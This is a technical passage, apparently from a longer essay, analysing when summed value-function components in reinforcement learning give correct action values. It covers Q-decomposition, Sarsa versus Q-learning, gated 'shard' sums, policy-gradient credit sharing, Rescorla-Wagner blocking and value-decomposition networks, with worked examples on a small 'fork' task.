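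An agent that adds the logits of separately optimized components would therefore differ from the agents in the exact theorems, even though it uses the same components.

### Chance and control

The theorem of van Niekerk and colleagues requires each action to have only one possible outcome, and they give a counterexample to show why. In the counterexample, the agent makes one choice and ends in a red, purple or blue state. The task is to reach purple or blue.

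| Action | Chance of red | Chance of purple | Chance of blue | Maximum | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Under the maximum, the agent picks a or b, although c always succeeds. The sum gets every value right here because chance decides which good the agent gets. The fork gives the opposite result because the agent makes that decision itself, which is the case the maximum suits. Most real environments contain both kinds of outcome, so neither rule is safe in general.

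Linearly solvable control allows some randomness, provided the agent can counteract it. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) states the condition that, for any positive reweighting of the default next-state probabilities, some policy must produce the resulting distribution. Deterministic environments meet this condition. For continuous systems, *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) requires noise and controls to act in the same subspace. For example, a boat that drifts only in directions it can also steer would qualify.

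*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) combines value functions using logical operations. It gives each value function an extra input, the goal the agent is heading for, and adds a large penalty for ending at any other goal. Taking the maximum of two such functions then solves "A or B", and taking the minimum solves "A and B". The value function for "not A" is the sum of the value functions for the task in which every goal is desirable and the task in which none is, minus the value function for A. These rules are exact when there is no discount, actions have deterministic outcomes and the tasks' rewards differ only at the goals.

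Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that with only two possible rewards at the goals, this algebra needs just two learned functions: one for the task in which every goal is desirable and one for the task in which none is. For any other task, the agent looks up each goal in one function or the other. The original method used extra base tasks, whose number grew with the logarithm of the number of goals. They also prove that when outcomes are random, some environments have a different best action for every non-empty set of desired goals, so no rule that combines a small number of value functions can handle them all. In a grid of rooms with 16 goals, where the agent sometimes slipped in the wrong direction, both methods stayed near the optimum when slips were rare and fell further below it as slips became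 more common.

### Whether the components must be optimal

All these exact results are about optimal components, but Todorov's proof only requires each component to satisfy the linear equation. A component can take negative values, in which case it is not the desirability of any proper control problem. Todorov built such components for a problem with 24,520 interior states. Combinations of 70 of them, or only 40, came close to the solution for a new final cost, except near the boundary, where the combined desirability was sometimes negative and so had no logarithm.

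Components needn't come from separate training runs either. Esterhuysen and Jonsson learn a table M(s, e) with one column for each possible ending e. Each column is the desirability function for a task in which only that ending is acceptable. For any set of final rewards, the optimal desirability is

z(s) = Σₑ M(s, e) · e^(R(e)/λ)

where R(e) is the reward at ending e and λ is the temperature. The agent can learn the whole table while following its default policy, without ever behaving optimally for any of the tasks. In a four-room environment with several goals, this transferred to new rewards better than successor features did, however many base policies those used.

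One stream of experience is enough to learn exact components, which is encouraging for a jointly trained agent. But the update for M depends on which ending occurred, and that can't be determined from the total reward for A plus B. There is also no obvious reason why an influence in a policy network should satisfy the linear equation.

### Bounds and corrections for other problems

The 2023 bounds of Adamczyk and colleagues allow random outcomes, a discount and rewards that differ in every state. If the new reward is a function of the old rewards, and that function meets certain conditions, then applying it to the old optimal values gives a bound on the new optimal value. The optimal value for "A or B", where the reward is the larger of the two, is at least the larger of the two old optimal values, while for "A and B", where the reward is the smaller, it is at most the smaller of them.

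For a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights αₖ, the bounds are

Σₖ αₖQₖ*(s, a) − Ĉ(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) ≤ Σₖ αₖQₖ*(s, a)

Here Ĉ is the optimal value function of an auxiliary task. The task's reward for an action in a given state is the action's summed score minus a one-step lookahead, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted highest summed score in the next state. For M in the fork, this reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and for every other action it is 0. The true value of M therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.8, and here it equals the lower bound.

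They also bound the loss from following the summed scores. Their bound covers only the choices after the present action, so we must add a forced step before the first state to apply it to the fork. The bound is then 0.81 and the actual loss is 0.09, so the bound is correct but loose, like the GPI bounds.

A corrective value function measures exactly what a composition leaves out. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* introduced one for weighted averages of rewards. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to any function of the rewards and showed that the correction is itself an optimal value function. The 2023 paper by Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni gives a version without regularization. If f combines the rewards, let V_f(s) be the highest score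 in state s when f combines the components' optimal values in the same way. Then

Q*(s, a) = V_f(s) + K*(s, a)

where K* is the optimal value function for the reward

κ(s, a) = f(r₁(s, a), …, rₙ(s, a)) + γ · E[V_f(s′)] − V_f(s)

and E is the average over possible next states. For the sum on the fork, V_f is 1.8 in the first state and 1 in the second. K* is −0.8 for L and R and −0.9 for M, so the corrected values are 1, 1 and 0.9, and M is no longer the favourite.

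The agent has to solve a new learning problem to find the correction K*. In the 2022 maze experiments, this took fewer rounds than learning the combined task from scratch. But a correction exists for bad compositions as well as good ones, so its existence is no evidence that the original scores were useful, though its size is more informative. The correction is the only term in these sums that the agent learns from the total reward. The other components stay fixed, whereas joint training would change all the terms at once.

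Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the optimal value starting from any bounded estimate, even one that isn't the value function of any task. They measure how far the estimate is from satisfying the usual recursion and multiply the worst error by γ / (1 − γ). The estimate only has to be bounded, and an influence in a jointly trained agent easily meets that condition. On the fork, using the summed scores as the estimate gives upper limits of exactly 1, 1 and 0.9, but lower limits of about −7. These limits apply to what the best policy could earn and don't guarantee anything about an agent that follows the estimate.

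### What each result assumes

| Result | Combination rule | Must components be optimal? | Must features be shared? | Conditions on dynamics | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPI, basic theorem | Maximum of values for the current reward | No, but each must be close to some policy's value | No | None | At least as good as every component policy, minus an error term |
| GPI, transfer bound | The same | Each policy must be optimal for its own task | In the first version only | None | A limit on the distance from the optimum |
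| Positive weighted sum, Adamczyk and colleagues | Sum of values | Yes | No | None | An upper bound on the optimal value; a lower bound after learning Ĉ |
| Linearly solvable control, Todorov | Weighted sum of desirabilities | They must solve the linear equation | No, but costs may differ only at the end | The agent can reweight next states freely | Exact |
| Entropy-regularized composition, van Niekerk and colleagues | Log-sum-exp; the maximum at zero temperature | Yes | No, but rewards may differ only at the end | Certain outcomes, no discount | Exact |
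| Boolean algebra, Nangue Tasse and colleagues | Maximum, minimum and negation | Yes, for every goal | No, but rewards may differ only at the goals | Certain outcomes, no discount | Exact |
| Corrected composition, Adamczyk and colleagues | Any function of the values, plus a learned correction | Yes as stated, though the correction works for any estimate | No | None | Exact once the agent has learned the correction |
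| Bounds from an estimate, Adamczyk and colleagues | Any | No | No | None | Upper and lower limits on the optimal value, often loose |

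## Separate rewards learned under one shared policy

Adding separately optimized values overestimates the value of M because each value is calculated for a different choice in the second state. A simple fix is to keep a separate reward for each component but have every component learn from what the whole agent goes on to do. The sum is then correct, even if no component is optimal for its own reward.

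### Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build an agent out of subagents. Each subagent has its own reward function, runs its own learning process and reports a Q-value for every available action. A central arbitrator adds these values for each action and takes the action with the largest total. The arbitrator does not learn, so the agent's behavior depends on how the subagents learn their Q-values.

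Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_A units of A and arrives in state s′. Q-learning, the most familiar method, updates the component for A like this:

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [r_A + γ · max over a′ of Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The update moves the old estimate part of the way toward a newer one. The newer one uses the best next action for A, whether or not the agent will take it. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the next action a′ that the agent really takes:

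Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · [r_A + γ · Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)]

In the second state of the fork, the component for A scores taking A at 1 and taking B at 0. Local Q-learning therefore always pulls this component's score for M toward 0.9, even when the agent goes on to take B. Local Sarsa pulls it toward 0.9 when the agent takes A and toward 0 when it takes B. With Q-learning, the components end up at their separate optima, and M gets the familiar sum of 1.8. This mistake is usually called the illusion of control. Kropotov (2020) explains in *Using Reinforcement Learning and Task Decomposition for Learning to Play Doom* that the update treats each module as if it will choose all future actions, when the arbitrator chooses them.

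Russell and Zimdars found that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy and local Q-learning to a suboptimal one. They illustrated this in two domains where the agent had to coordinate several behaviours. In the same year, Sprague and Ballard published the GM-Sarsa(0) algorithm in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes local Sarsa and GM-Sarsa(0) as equivalent.

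Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran into the illusion of control when they trained an agent with one component for each of two moral theories on grid-world versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the agent can stop the trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it first has to lie to the guard protecting him. With local Q-learning, the agent often lied and then didn't push, which broke the rule against lying without saving anyone. With their version of local Sarsa, it never did this.

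### Why the sum is correct

The reason is that evaluating a fixed policy is a linear operation. If the reward is w_A · r_A + w_B · r_B and the agent follows a policy π, then

Q^π(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (w_A · r_A,ₜ + w_B · r_B,ₜ)] = w_A · Q_A^π(s, a) + w_B · Q_B^π(s, a)

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The policy can be any policy at all, including a terrible one. The bound on summed optima came from replacing Q_A^π with the larger Q_A*, and here nobody makes that replacement.

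The table shows M's values on the fork for several habits in the second state.

| How often the agent takes A in the second state | Value of M in A | Value of M in B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Three times in four | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| Half the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Never | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

L and R each have a sum of 1, so the agent correctly avoids M however it divides its later choices.

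This covers evaluation, but the agent also has to improve its policy. The two Sarsa updates use the same step size, discount and next action, so the total of the two components' values changes exactly as a single value function would under Sarsa with the whole reward. Given the same starting totals and random numbers, an agent with two components would make the same choices throughout training as an agent with one. Results about ordinary Sarsa therefore apply to the total. In small problems where the agent can store a separate number for every state and action, it reaches the best policy if it keeps trying every action in every state, shrinks its step size at a suitable rate and gradually stops exploring. The first version of *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, by Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, contains a close variant in which every component updates toward the action with the highest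 total instead of the action taken. The total then follows ordinary Q-learning on the whole reward.

So the agent becomes optimal because it keeps choosing the highest total, but its components may remain far from optimal, as the component for A does in an agent that always takes B.

The fork also doesn't determine how value is divided between the components. A and B are equally good in the second state, so one agent may learn to take A there and another to take B. The first agent divides M's value as 0.9 and 0, and the second as 0 and 0.9, but both act the same way in the first state. Shard theorists would expect this kind of path dependence, and it doesn't change the total.

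### What a component can assume about the rest

Laroche and colleagues call the components advisors and sort them by the policy they evaluate. An egocentric advisor evaluates its own best policy, as in local Q-learning. An agnostic advisor evaluates a policy that acts at random. An empathic advisor evaluates the policy of the whole agent.

Egocentric advice can keep an agent waiting forever, as happens on the fork if M leads back to the first state. Laroche and colleagues call a state where this happens an attractor and derive when one arises. In one case, the agent can collect a reward r₁, collect a reward r₂ or stay put, and collecting either reward ends the episode. It stays put whenever the discount factor γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which means any γ above 0.5 if the rewards are equal.

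Attractors can occur even without a dedicated action for doing nothing. In another of their examples, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away. A step toward one fruit takes it further from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³, while walking into the wall scores 3γ². With a discount factor γ of 0.9, these scores are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely. They prove that there are no attractors if the agent can undo every action, no reward is negative and γ is at most 1 divided by one less than the number of actions. With four actions, γ can be at most a third, which would make the agent very short-sighted. They also prove that attractors can't occur when no action is worse for any advisor than losing a turn. Scheduling problems, one of Russell and Zimdars's two test domains, can meet this condition, but the absence of attractors doesn't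 make egocentric advice optimal.

Agnostic advisors all evaluate the same random policy, so linearity applies and the sum of their values is correct for that policy. But the value of behaving randomly is often a poor guide to choosing the next action. For example, an agent that treats its own later steps as random will refuse to cross a bridge, because random steps could take it over the edge.

Empathic advisors give the optimal policy only if each advisor observes the full state, a condition that the fork is too simple to show. An advisor that observes only part of the state can't determine what the other advisors will favour, so it can only estimate what the agent will do. For instance, if the advisor for A couldn't observe whether B was available, it couldn't determine how often the agent would pass up A. Laroche and colleagues criticize Sprague and Ballard for not addressing this problem.

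This condition is awkward because smaller state spaces are a large part of the appeal of decomposition. In a world that Simpkins and Isbell adapted from Sprague and Ballard, a rabbit looks for food and avoids a wolf on a grid of 25 squares. A single learner that tracks all three has 25³ = 15,625 states, while a module that tracks only the rabbit and either the food or the wolf has 25² = 625.

Laroche and colleagues tested all three kinds of advisor on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man with about 10²⁸ states. The player earned 1 for each fruit and lost 10 for touching a ghost. Each of the 75 possible fruit positions had an advisor that saw only the player's position and whether that fruit was still there. At a discount of 0.9, the egocentric agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. It scored barely better than a simple linear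 Q-learner. The agnostic agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent was nearly optimal after ten training epochs, despite having no guarantee with such limited advisors.

An egocentric agent with a discount of 0.4 did just as well and trained a little faster. Going to the nearest fruit is a fine strategy in this game, and a low discount gives forecasts of distant fruit little weight. This may partly explain why, as *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, decomposing the reward has worked well in practice even though the sum of local Q-learners isn't optimal. But when the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, the egocentric agent lost track of distant fruit because of its short horizon, and the empathic agent did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

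### Deep agents with decomposed rewards

Sarsa has a weakness of its own. Agents explore during training, and the components learn the value of that exploring policy, but people usually switch exploration off afterwards. This mattered to Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, who wanted to explain an agent's choices by showing how much of each kind of reward it expected. Their method, drQ, finds the action with the highest total in the next state and updates every component toward its own score for that action. They proved that in small problems each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. (The fork shows that this needs some rule for breaking ties, since there the optimal policy isn't unique.)

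They also trained neural-network versions. In a grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the versions based on drQ and on Sarsa both learned the best policy, and their components came very close to the true values. The version with local Q-learning failed. In a square directly below some treasure, it moved sideways into a wall until the episode ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so its gold component favored the other actions, which left open the possibility of fetching gold first. The agent therefore acted as if it could collect both. M is attractive on the fork for the same reason.

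In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the reward was split into eight parts, including penalties for using fuel and for crashing, and a bonus for landing safely. The drQ and Sarsa agents learned to land consistently, but the local Q-learning agent kept getting worse as training continued.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the idea to actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and others to estimate values. They gave the value networks in soft actor-critic, a widely used method, a separate output for each part of the reward, and compared the result with the original in eight simulated control tasks. The simplest version did significantly worse, so they made two changes to fix it.

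The first change concerns how soft actor-critic limits overestimation. It trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate, because learned values tend to be too high. The simplest version took the lower estimate for each component, but the sum of those estimates can be below both networks' totals, which made values too low. The corrected version took every component from whichever network had the lower total. The second change addressed conflicts between components that share a network's parameters, since an update that improves one component's prediction can worsen another's. It adjusted each update to help the component that was improving least.

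With both changes, the decomposed agent did slightly better overall than the original, though its results varied more. Without the second change, it did worse than the original on Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged walker, where episodes rarely ended early but caused large errors when they did. The equation for the sum of values is exact, but components can still interfere with each other while they learn. Influences in a single network could interfere in the same way.

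### What fixed weights allow

All these results hold when some components count for more than others, as long as the weights stay fixed. As with successor features, one can change the weights after training and re-evaluate the same policy.

A badly chosen weight gives correct values for the wrong reward. Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, to imitate two programmers using different scales, and the GM-Sarsa rabbit's score dropped. The module had originally received 0.1 for every step without meeting the wolf. After the change it received 1, as much as the food module received for a meal, so the rabbit could earn a high reward just by staying alive. The summed values were still correct for the new reward, but the experimenters scored the rabbit by a different one.

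Ecoffet and Lehman chose weights to avoid this sort of problem, since there is no agreed way to convert one moral theory's scores into another's. They divided each theory's scores by the typical spread of those scores, then multiplied the result by the theory's credence, meaning how likely the designer thought it was to be true. They averaged the spread over the states the agent encounters, so a theory has the same weight in every state. Once the spreads settle, training is equivalent to training a single learner on a weighted reward. The spreads may never settle, because they depend on the policy, which depends on the weights. They did settle in the main experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example where they can't.

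Weights like these can change with factors that should not matter. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under its rival, which an agent following either theory would never choose. This increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which reduced their weight and changed the agent's decision in many cases.

### Gates that change with the state

A shard's gate changes from one situation to the next, so the sum of values can be wrong even if every component is perfectly accurate. The size of the error follows from linearity, but the derivation below doesn't come from any of these papers.

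Suppose first that the gates reflect what the goods are really worth in each state. The reward at step t is then Σᵢ gᵢ(sₜ) · rᵢ,ₜ. Each component has learned the value of its own plain reward rᵢ under the agent's policy π. In state s₀ the agent adds the components using the gates as they are now:

G(s₀, a) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s₀) · Qᵢ^π(s₀, a)

This applies today's gates to every future reward, while the true value applies the gates of the state where each reward arrives. Subtracting one from the other gives

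Q^π(s₀, a) − G(s₀, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (gᵢ(sₜ) − gᵢ(s₀)) · rᵢ,ₜ]

We can call this the gate-drift error. It adds up, over all future steps, the change in each gate times the reward its component receives at that step. The term for t = 0 is always zero, so immediate rewards cause no error. Calculating the other terms requires knowing when each kind of reward will arrive. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits a value by both reward component and time step, which would be enough if the gates changed on a known schedule. If they change unpredictably, the calculation also requires knowing how they vary with the rewards.

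In a two-step example, both gates are 1 in the first state of the fork. In the second state, the gate for A rises to 1.5 while the gate for B stays at 1. The agent will then take A if it reaches that state, so the components' scores for M are 0.9 and 0.

| Action | Gated sum in the first state | True value | Gate-drift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 | 0.9 × (1.5 − 1) × 1 = 0.45 |

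M is now the best action, because A will be worth more by the time the agent reaches it. The gated sum still ranks M last because it weights A by its current worth, so the agent chooses L or R and loses 0.35.

On the fork, drift can't cause the opposite mistake. If the gates aren't negative and at least one is open, the gated sum for M is at most 0.9 times the larger gate, and either L or R scores that gate's full value. In general, the error can go either way. If no gate moves more than δ from its present value, and the absolute values of the component rewards add up to at most R in any step, the error is at most δRγ / (1 − γ). Here that limit is 0.5 × 1 × 9 = 4.5, ten times the actual error, because it allows for rewards and drift that continue forever.

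The error disappears if each component's training reward includes the gate. A component trained on gᵢ(s) · rᵢ would score M at 1.35 in A, and adding the components without further gates would be exact. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related approach for agents whose goals have strict priorities. Simple weights can't enforce strict priorities, because a minor goal with large enough rewards will still override a major one. The method therefore transforms the subtasks so that their values can be added.

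Shard theorists, though, usually have in mind a case where the reward stays the same and the context changes only which influences are active. Each component can still correctly forecast its own reward, but the gated sum differs from the true value by Σᵢ (gᵢ(s) − 1) · Qᵢ^π(s, a). The only gates that affect this error are those in the present state. The ranking of the actions stays correct if all the gates are equal and above zero, but if the gates differ, the agent decides as though the relative values of the goods had changed. For example, if a smell of A halves the gate for B, the agent takes L even when R gives 1.5 units of B, because half of 1.5 is less than 1. Choosing the highest gated sum no longer guarantees an improvement in total reward, so the argument that the agent becomes optimal fails.

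Engineers sometimes let the weights vary. Laroche and colleagues mention a fruit-collecting agent whose designers adjusted its weights according to how much fruit was left, because avoiding distant ghosts kept it from finishing the last few pieces. Simpkins and Isbell trained an arbitrator to choose one module to control the rabbit in each state, which amounts to giving that module a weight of one and the others zero. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by ten didn't affect the arbitrator, and it worked equally well with modules trained by Q-learning or Sarsa. But this method doesn't add values, and the experimenters had to write a separate overall reward to teach the arbitrator when to switch.

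A component can also appear to switch on and off even though its weight never changes. MacGlashan and colleagues measured a component's influence by how much the agent's preferred action would change without it, so a component that adds the same amount to every action has no influence, however large that amount is. In one run of a two-legged walker on an obstacle course, the component for moving forward dominated almost all decisions. The component for falling dominated in two places: at the edge of a pit, and later when the walker got stuck. Its weight was constant, but the actions differed more in their risk of a fall at those moments. An outside observer might well describe this component as a shard that danger activates. This is the most favourable case for applying the theorem to shards, because this kind of contextual activation leaves the sum correct.

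No component in these agents had to be optimal for its own reward. For the sum to be correct, however, the gates had to be steady or built into the learning targets, and each component needed a separate reward signal. Russell and Zimdars's subagents receive r_A and r_B separately at every update. An ordinarily trained agent receives only the total of the two, so a shard that favours A has no separate r_A to learn from.

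## How one reward shapes several influences at once

An influence with no reward signal of its own can learn only from how well the whole agent did. If several influences are active when a reward arrives, they all receive the same signal, and the reward doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them. What each one learns depends on its gate, its starting scores and, most of all, which other influences were active while it was learning.

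### One advantage for every active influence

Policy-gradient methods train a policy by making successful actions more likely. After the agent takes action a in state s, the method compares the result with what the agent usually gets from s. The difference is the advantage:

Adv(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here V^π(s) is the average of the action values in s, weighted by how often the policy π chooses each action. The method then changes every parameter θ of the policy by

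Δθ = η · Adv(s, a) · ∂ log π(a|s) / ∂θ

where η is a small step size.

Applying this standard update to the gated sum takes only the chain rule, though the result for shards doesn't come from a published paper. Suppose the gates stay fixed and each influence stores a separate score for every state and action. Raising the logit of some action b by a small amount changes log π(a|s) by that amount times (1[b = a] − π(b|s)), where 1[b = a] is 1 if b is the action the agent took and 0 otherwise. Raising fᵢ(s, b) raises the logit by gᵢ(s) times as much. Therefore

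Δfᵢ(s, b) = η · Adv(s, a) · gᵢ(s) · (1[b = a] − π(b|s))

The influences differ only in their gates. They share one advantage, which comes from the total reward under the whole agent's policy.

Suppose an agent on the fork chooses L, R and M each a third of the time. The average value is 0.967, so L and R each have an advantage of 0.033 and M has one of −0.067. Averaged over the agent's choices, an influence with its gate at 1 gains 0.011η on each of L and R and loses 0.022η on M. An influence with its gate at 0.5 changes by half as much. Even if one of them began with a preference for A, the update pushes it equally toward L and R.

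When both gates are 1, the two influences' scores always change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. In this simplified setting, training can't turn two identical influences into one that favours A and one that favours B. Any specialization must come from different starting scores, different gates, or differences in what the influences can detect.

Training usually changes the gates too. The same calculation gives

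Δgᵢ(s) = η · Adv(s, a) · (fᵢ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) · fᵢ(s, b))

A gate opens further when its influence gave a successful action a higher score than its own average. This is the closest the policy gradient comes to rewarding an influence individually, but success is still measured by the total reward. An influence also learns faster once its gate has opened, so an early lead over the others can grow.

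The factor (1[b = a] − π(b|s)) creates competition between the influences. If the agent takes an action that had a probability of one third, the factor for that action is 0.67. If the other influences have already made the action 99 percent likely, the factor is only 0.01. An influence that becomes active late therefore learns very little from an action the agent has already mastered, even if the influence would have been useful on its own.

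### Learning from a shared error

Psychologists worked out the effects of this kind of competition in the 1970s, while studying how animals learn that a cue such as a tone or a light predicts food or a shock. An older rule gave each cue its own error:

ΔV_X = β · (λ − V_X)

where V_X is the strength of the association between cue X and the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome supports, and β is a learning rate. Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, describes the "slight, but critical change" that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner made to it:

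ΔV_X = β · (λ − ΣVᵢ)

The sum includes all the cues present, so learning about each cue depends on the error in their joint prediction. *How common is a common error term?* calls this error a common error term.

Let λ be 1 and β be 0.2. A cue on its own reaches 0.2 after one trial and 0.36 after two, and approaches 1. Two new cues that always appear together also gain 0.2 each on the first trial. Their joint prediction is then 0.4, so each gains only 0.12 on the second trial and eventually levels off at 0.5. If one cue has reached 1 before the other is added, no error remains and the added cue stays at 0, an effect called blocking.

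*Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) describes how Leon Kamin discovered blocking in rats. The rats were pressing a bar for food when a noise came on, followed by a shock. After 16 such trials, Kamin added a light to the noise for eight more. The light alone then barely interrupted their bar-pressing, while rats that had only the eight trials with both cues almost stopped pressing when they saw it. Fifteen later experiments by another group failed to find blocking. Seraganian attributes this to their design, including cues that were too similar or differed too much in how noticeable they were.

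That dispute is about animals, and its outcome doesn't affect the math. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, points out that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is the same as least mean squares, an old engineering method for training a weighted sum to predict a number. Any sum of scores trained by gradient descent on its squared error will show the same competition.

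The split in strength between cues depends on their learning rates. In the full version of the rule, each cue has its own rate, and cues that start at 0 and always appear together end up with strengths proportional to their rates. Gates have a similar effect. If the total is Σᵢ gᵢfᵢ, the gate gᵢ scales both how fast fᵢ changes and how much that change affects the total, so the contributions gᵢfᵢ grow in proportion to the squares of the gates. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 give contributions of 0.8 and 0.2 of the total.

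A stranger consequence of the shared error is overexpectation, which Sharp describes. Two cues each reach a value of 1 separately and then appear together. Their joint prediction is 2 but the outcome is still worth 1, so both cues fall to 0.5, even though the outcome followed on every trial.

The same thing can happen on the fork. The separately optimized components for A and B each give M a score of 0.9, for a sum of 1.8. If the agent keeps training them together with equal gates, and tries M often enough, the shared error lowers both scores to 0.45. The scores for L and R stay the same because they were already correct. The new score of 0.45 is the value of M in each good to an agent that chooses by coin toss in the second state. Joint training has corrected the sum by turning the separately optimized components into value functions for a shared policy, which removes the property that theorems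 about separate optima assume.

A shared error can also give a cue a negative strength even when nothing bad has happened. Suppose reward follows cue A alone but not A and B together. Gershman explains that B must then gain a negative weight to cancel the prediction from A. In a trained agent, a negative score for an action could likewise offset another influence that scores the action too high, so it need not indicate aversion.

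Researchers found a related effect in neural-network classifiers and named it gradient starvation. A classifier usually learns by minimizing cross-entropy, whose gradient has the same factor, 1[b = a] − π(b|s), with the correct label in place of the action taken. Once one feature allows the network to classify an example confidently, that example adds little to the gradient for learning other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first would reduce the trained network's response to the second. In one demonstration, a small network had to separate two curved clusters of points. When the data were shifted slightly so that a nearly straight boundary could separate the clusters, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Training for longer, changing the optimizer and adding several standard regularizers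 didn't help.

Language models may show a similar effect. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on data showing an unwanted trait, with a prompt that already elicited the trait. The models later showed less of it without the prompt. The proposed explanation is that the prompt left less for training to change, much as an established cue leaves less for a new one to predict. But these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether the method would work with reinforcement learning.

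*The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) studies networks that are linear except for gates that switch pathways on and off. Pathways that are active together race to solve the task, and those that share the most structure across tasks learn fastest and come to dominate. If reinforcement learning agents behave similarly, an influence useful in many situations will tend to crowd out narrower ones active alongside it. That would be some evidence against a mind full of narrow shards. However, the race appeared only in networks with small starting weights. Networks with larger starting weights did just as well on the tasks they had practised, without developing shared pathways.

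### A team with one reward

The closest thing in reinforcement learning to a sum of influences trained by one reward is a method for teams. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, consider several agents that each choose their own action from their own limited view, while the environment gives one reward to the team. Their network has a component for each agent and predicts the team's future reward by adding the components:

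Q_tot(h, a) ≈ Σᵢ Q̃ᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed so far and aᵢ is its action. Training compares the total with the team's results and sends the error back through the sum into every component. Russell and Zimdars's subagents each learned from their own reward, but these components have none. Nothing in the method requires a component to be a value function for any particular reward.

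The components still sometimes separate sensibly. In a game called Fetch, two players cross a maze to pick up objects and carry them back. The team earns 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. After training, each player's component mostly rose just before that player's own pickups and deliveries, although the reward did not depend on which player had earned it. This is probably because each player saw only a small window of the maze, so its component often could not predict what the other player was about to do.

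The experiments also produced behaviour similar to blocking. When one central network controlled both players, one player sometimes learned a useful policy while the other stayed inactive. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem. The inactive player learned not to explore because its clumsy attempts would have hindered its partner and reduced the team's reward.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what such components converge to in each round of fitting. Let y(s, a) be the number the total is supposed to match, namely the immediate team reward plus the discounted best total in the next state. If there are n agents and each can observe the whole state, the best fit is

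Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = E[y(s, a) | aᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y(s, a)] + wᵢ(s)

E[y(s, a) | aᵢ] is the average result when agent i takes action aᵢ and the others behave as they did in the training data. The formula subtracts most of the overall average from this, because the sum over agents would otherwise count that average once for every agent. The last term, wᵢ(s), can be any number, as long as these terms sum to 0 across the agents.

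Consider an invented game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and the team earns a₁ + 2a₂. In the training data, both choose by tossing a coin. If agent 1 chooses a₁, the team earns a₁ + 1 on average, since agent 2 contributes 1 on average. The overall average is 1.5, and half of that is 0.75. With w as agent 1's arbitrary term, the components are

Q₁ = a₁ + 0.25 + w

Q₂ = 2a₂ − 0.25 − w

The two components add up to a₁ + 2a₂ for any value of w. Setting w = −0.25 makes them exactly a₁ and 2a₂, but nothing in training favours that value. The choice of w doesn't affect the agents' behaviour, because agent 1's component always scores action 1 higher than action 0 by exactly 1, and agent 2's by exactly 2. Each component therefore recovers its agent's preferences without being trained on a separate reward.

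This is possible because the payoff is a sum. If the team instead earned a reward of 1 only when both agents chose action 1, agent 1's preference for that action would equal the probability that agent 2 chose it in the data. The more often agent 2 chose action 1, the stronger the preference agent 1's component would learn, so the component would reflect the partner's habits as well as its own agent's abilities.

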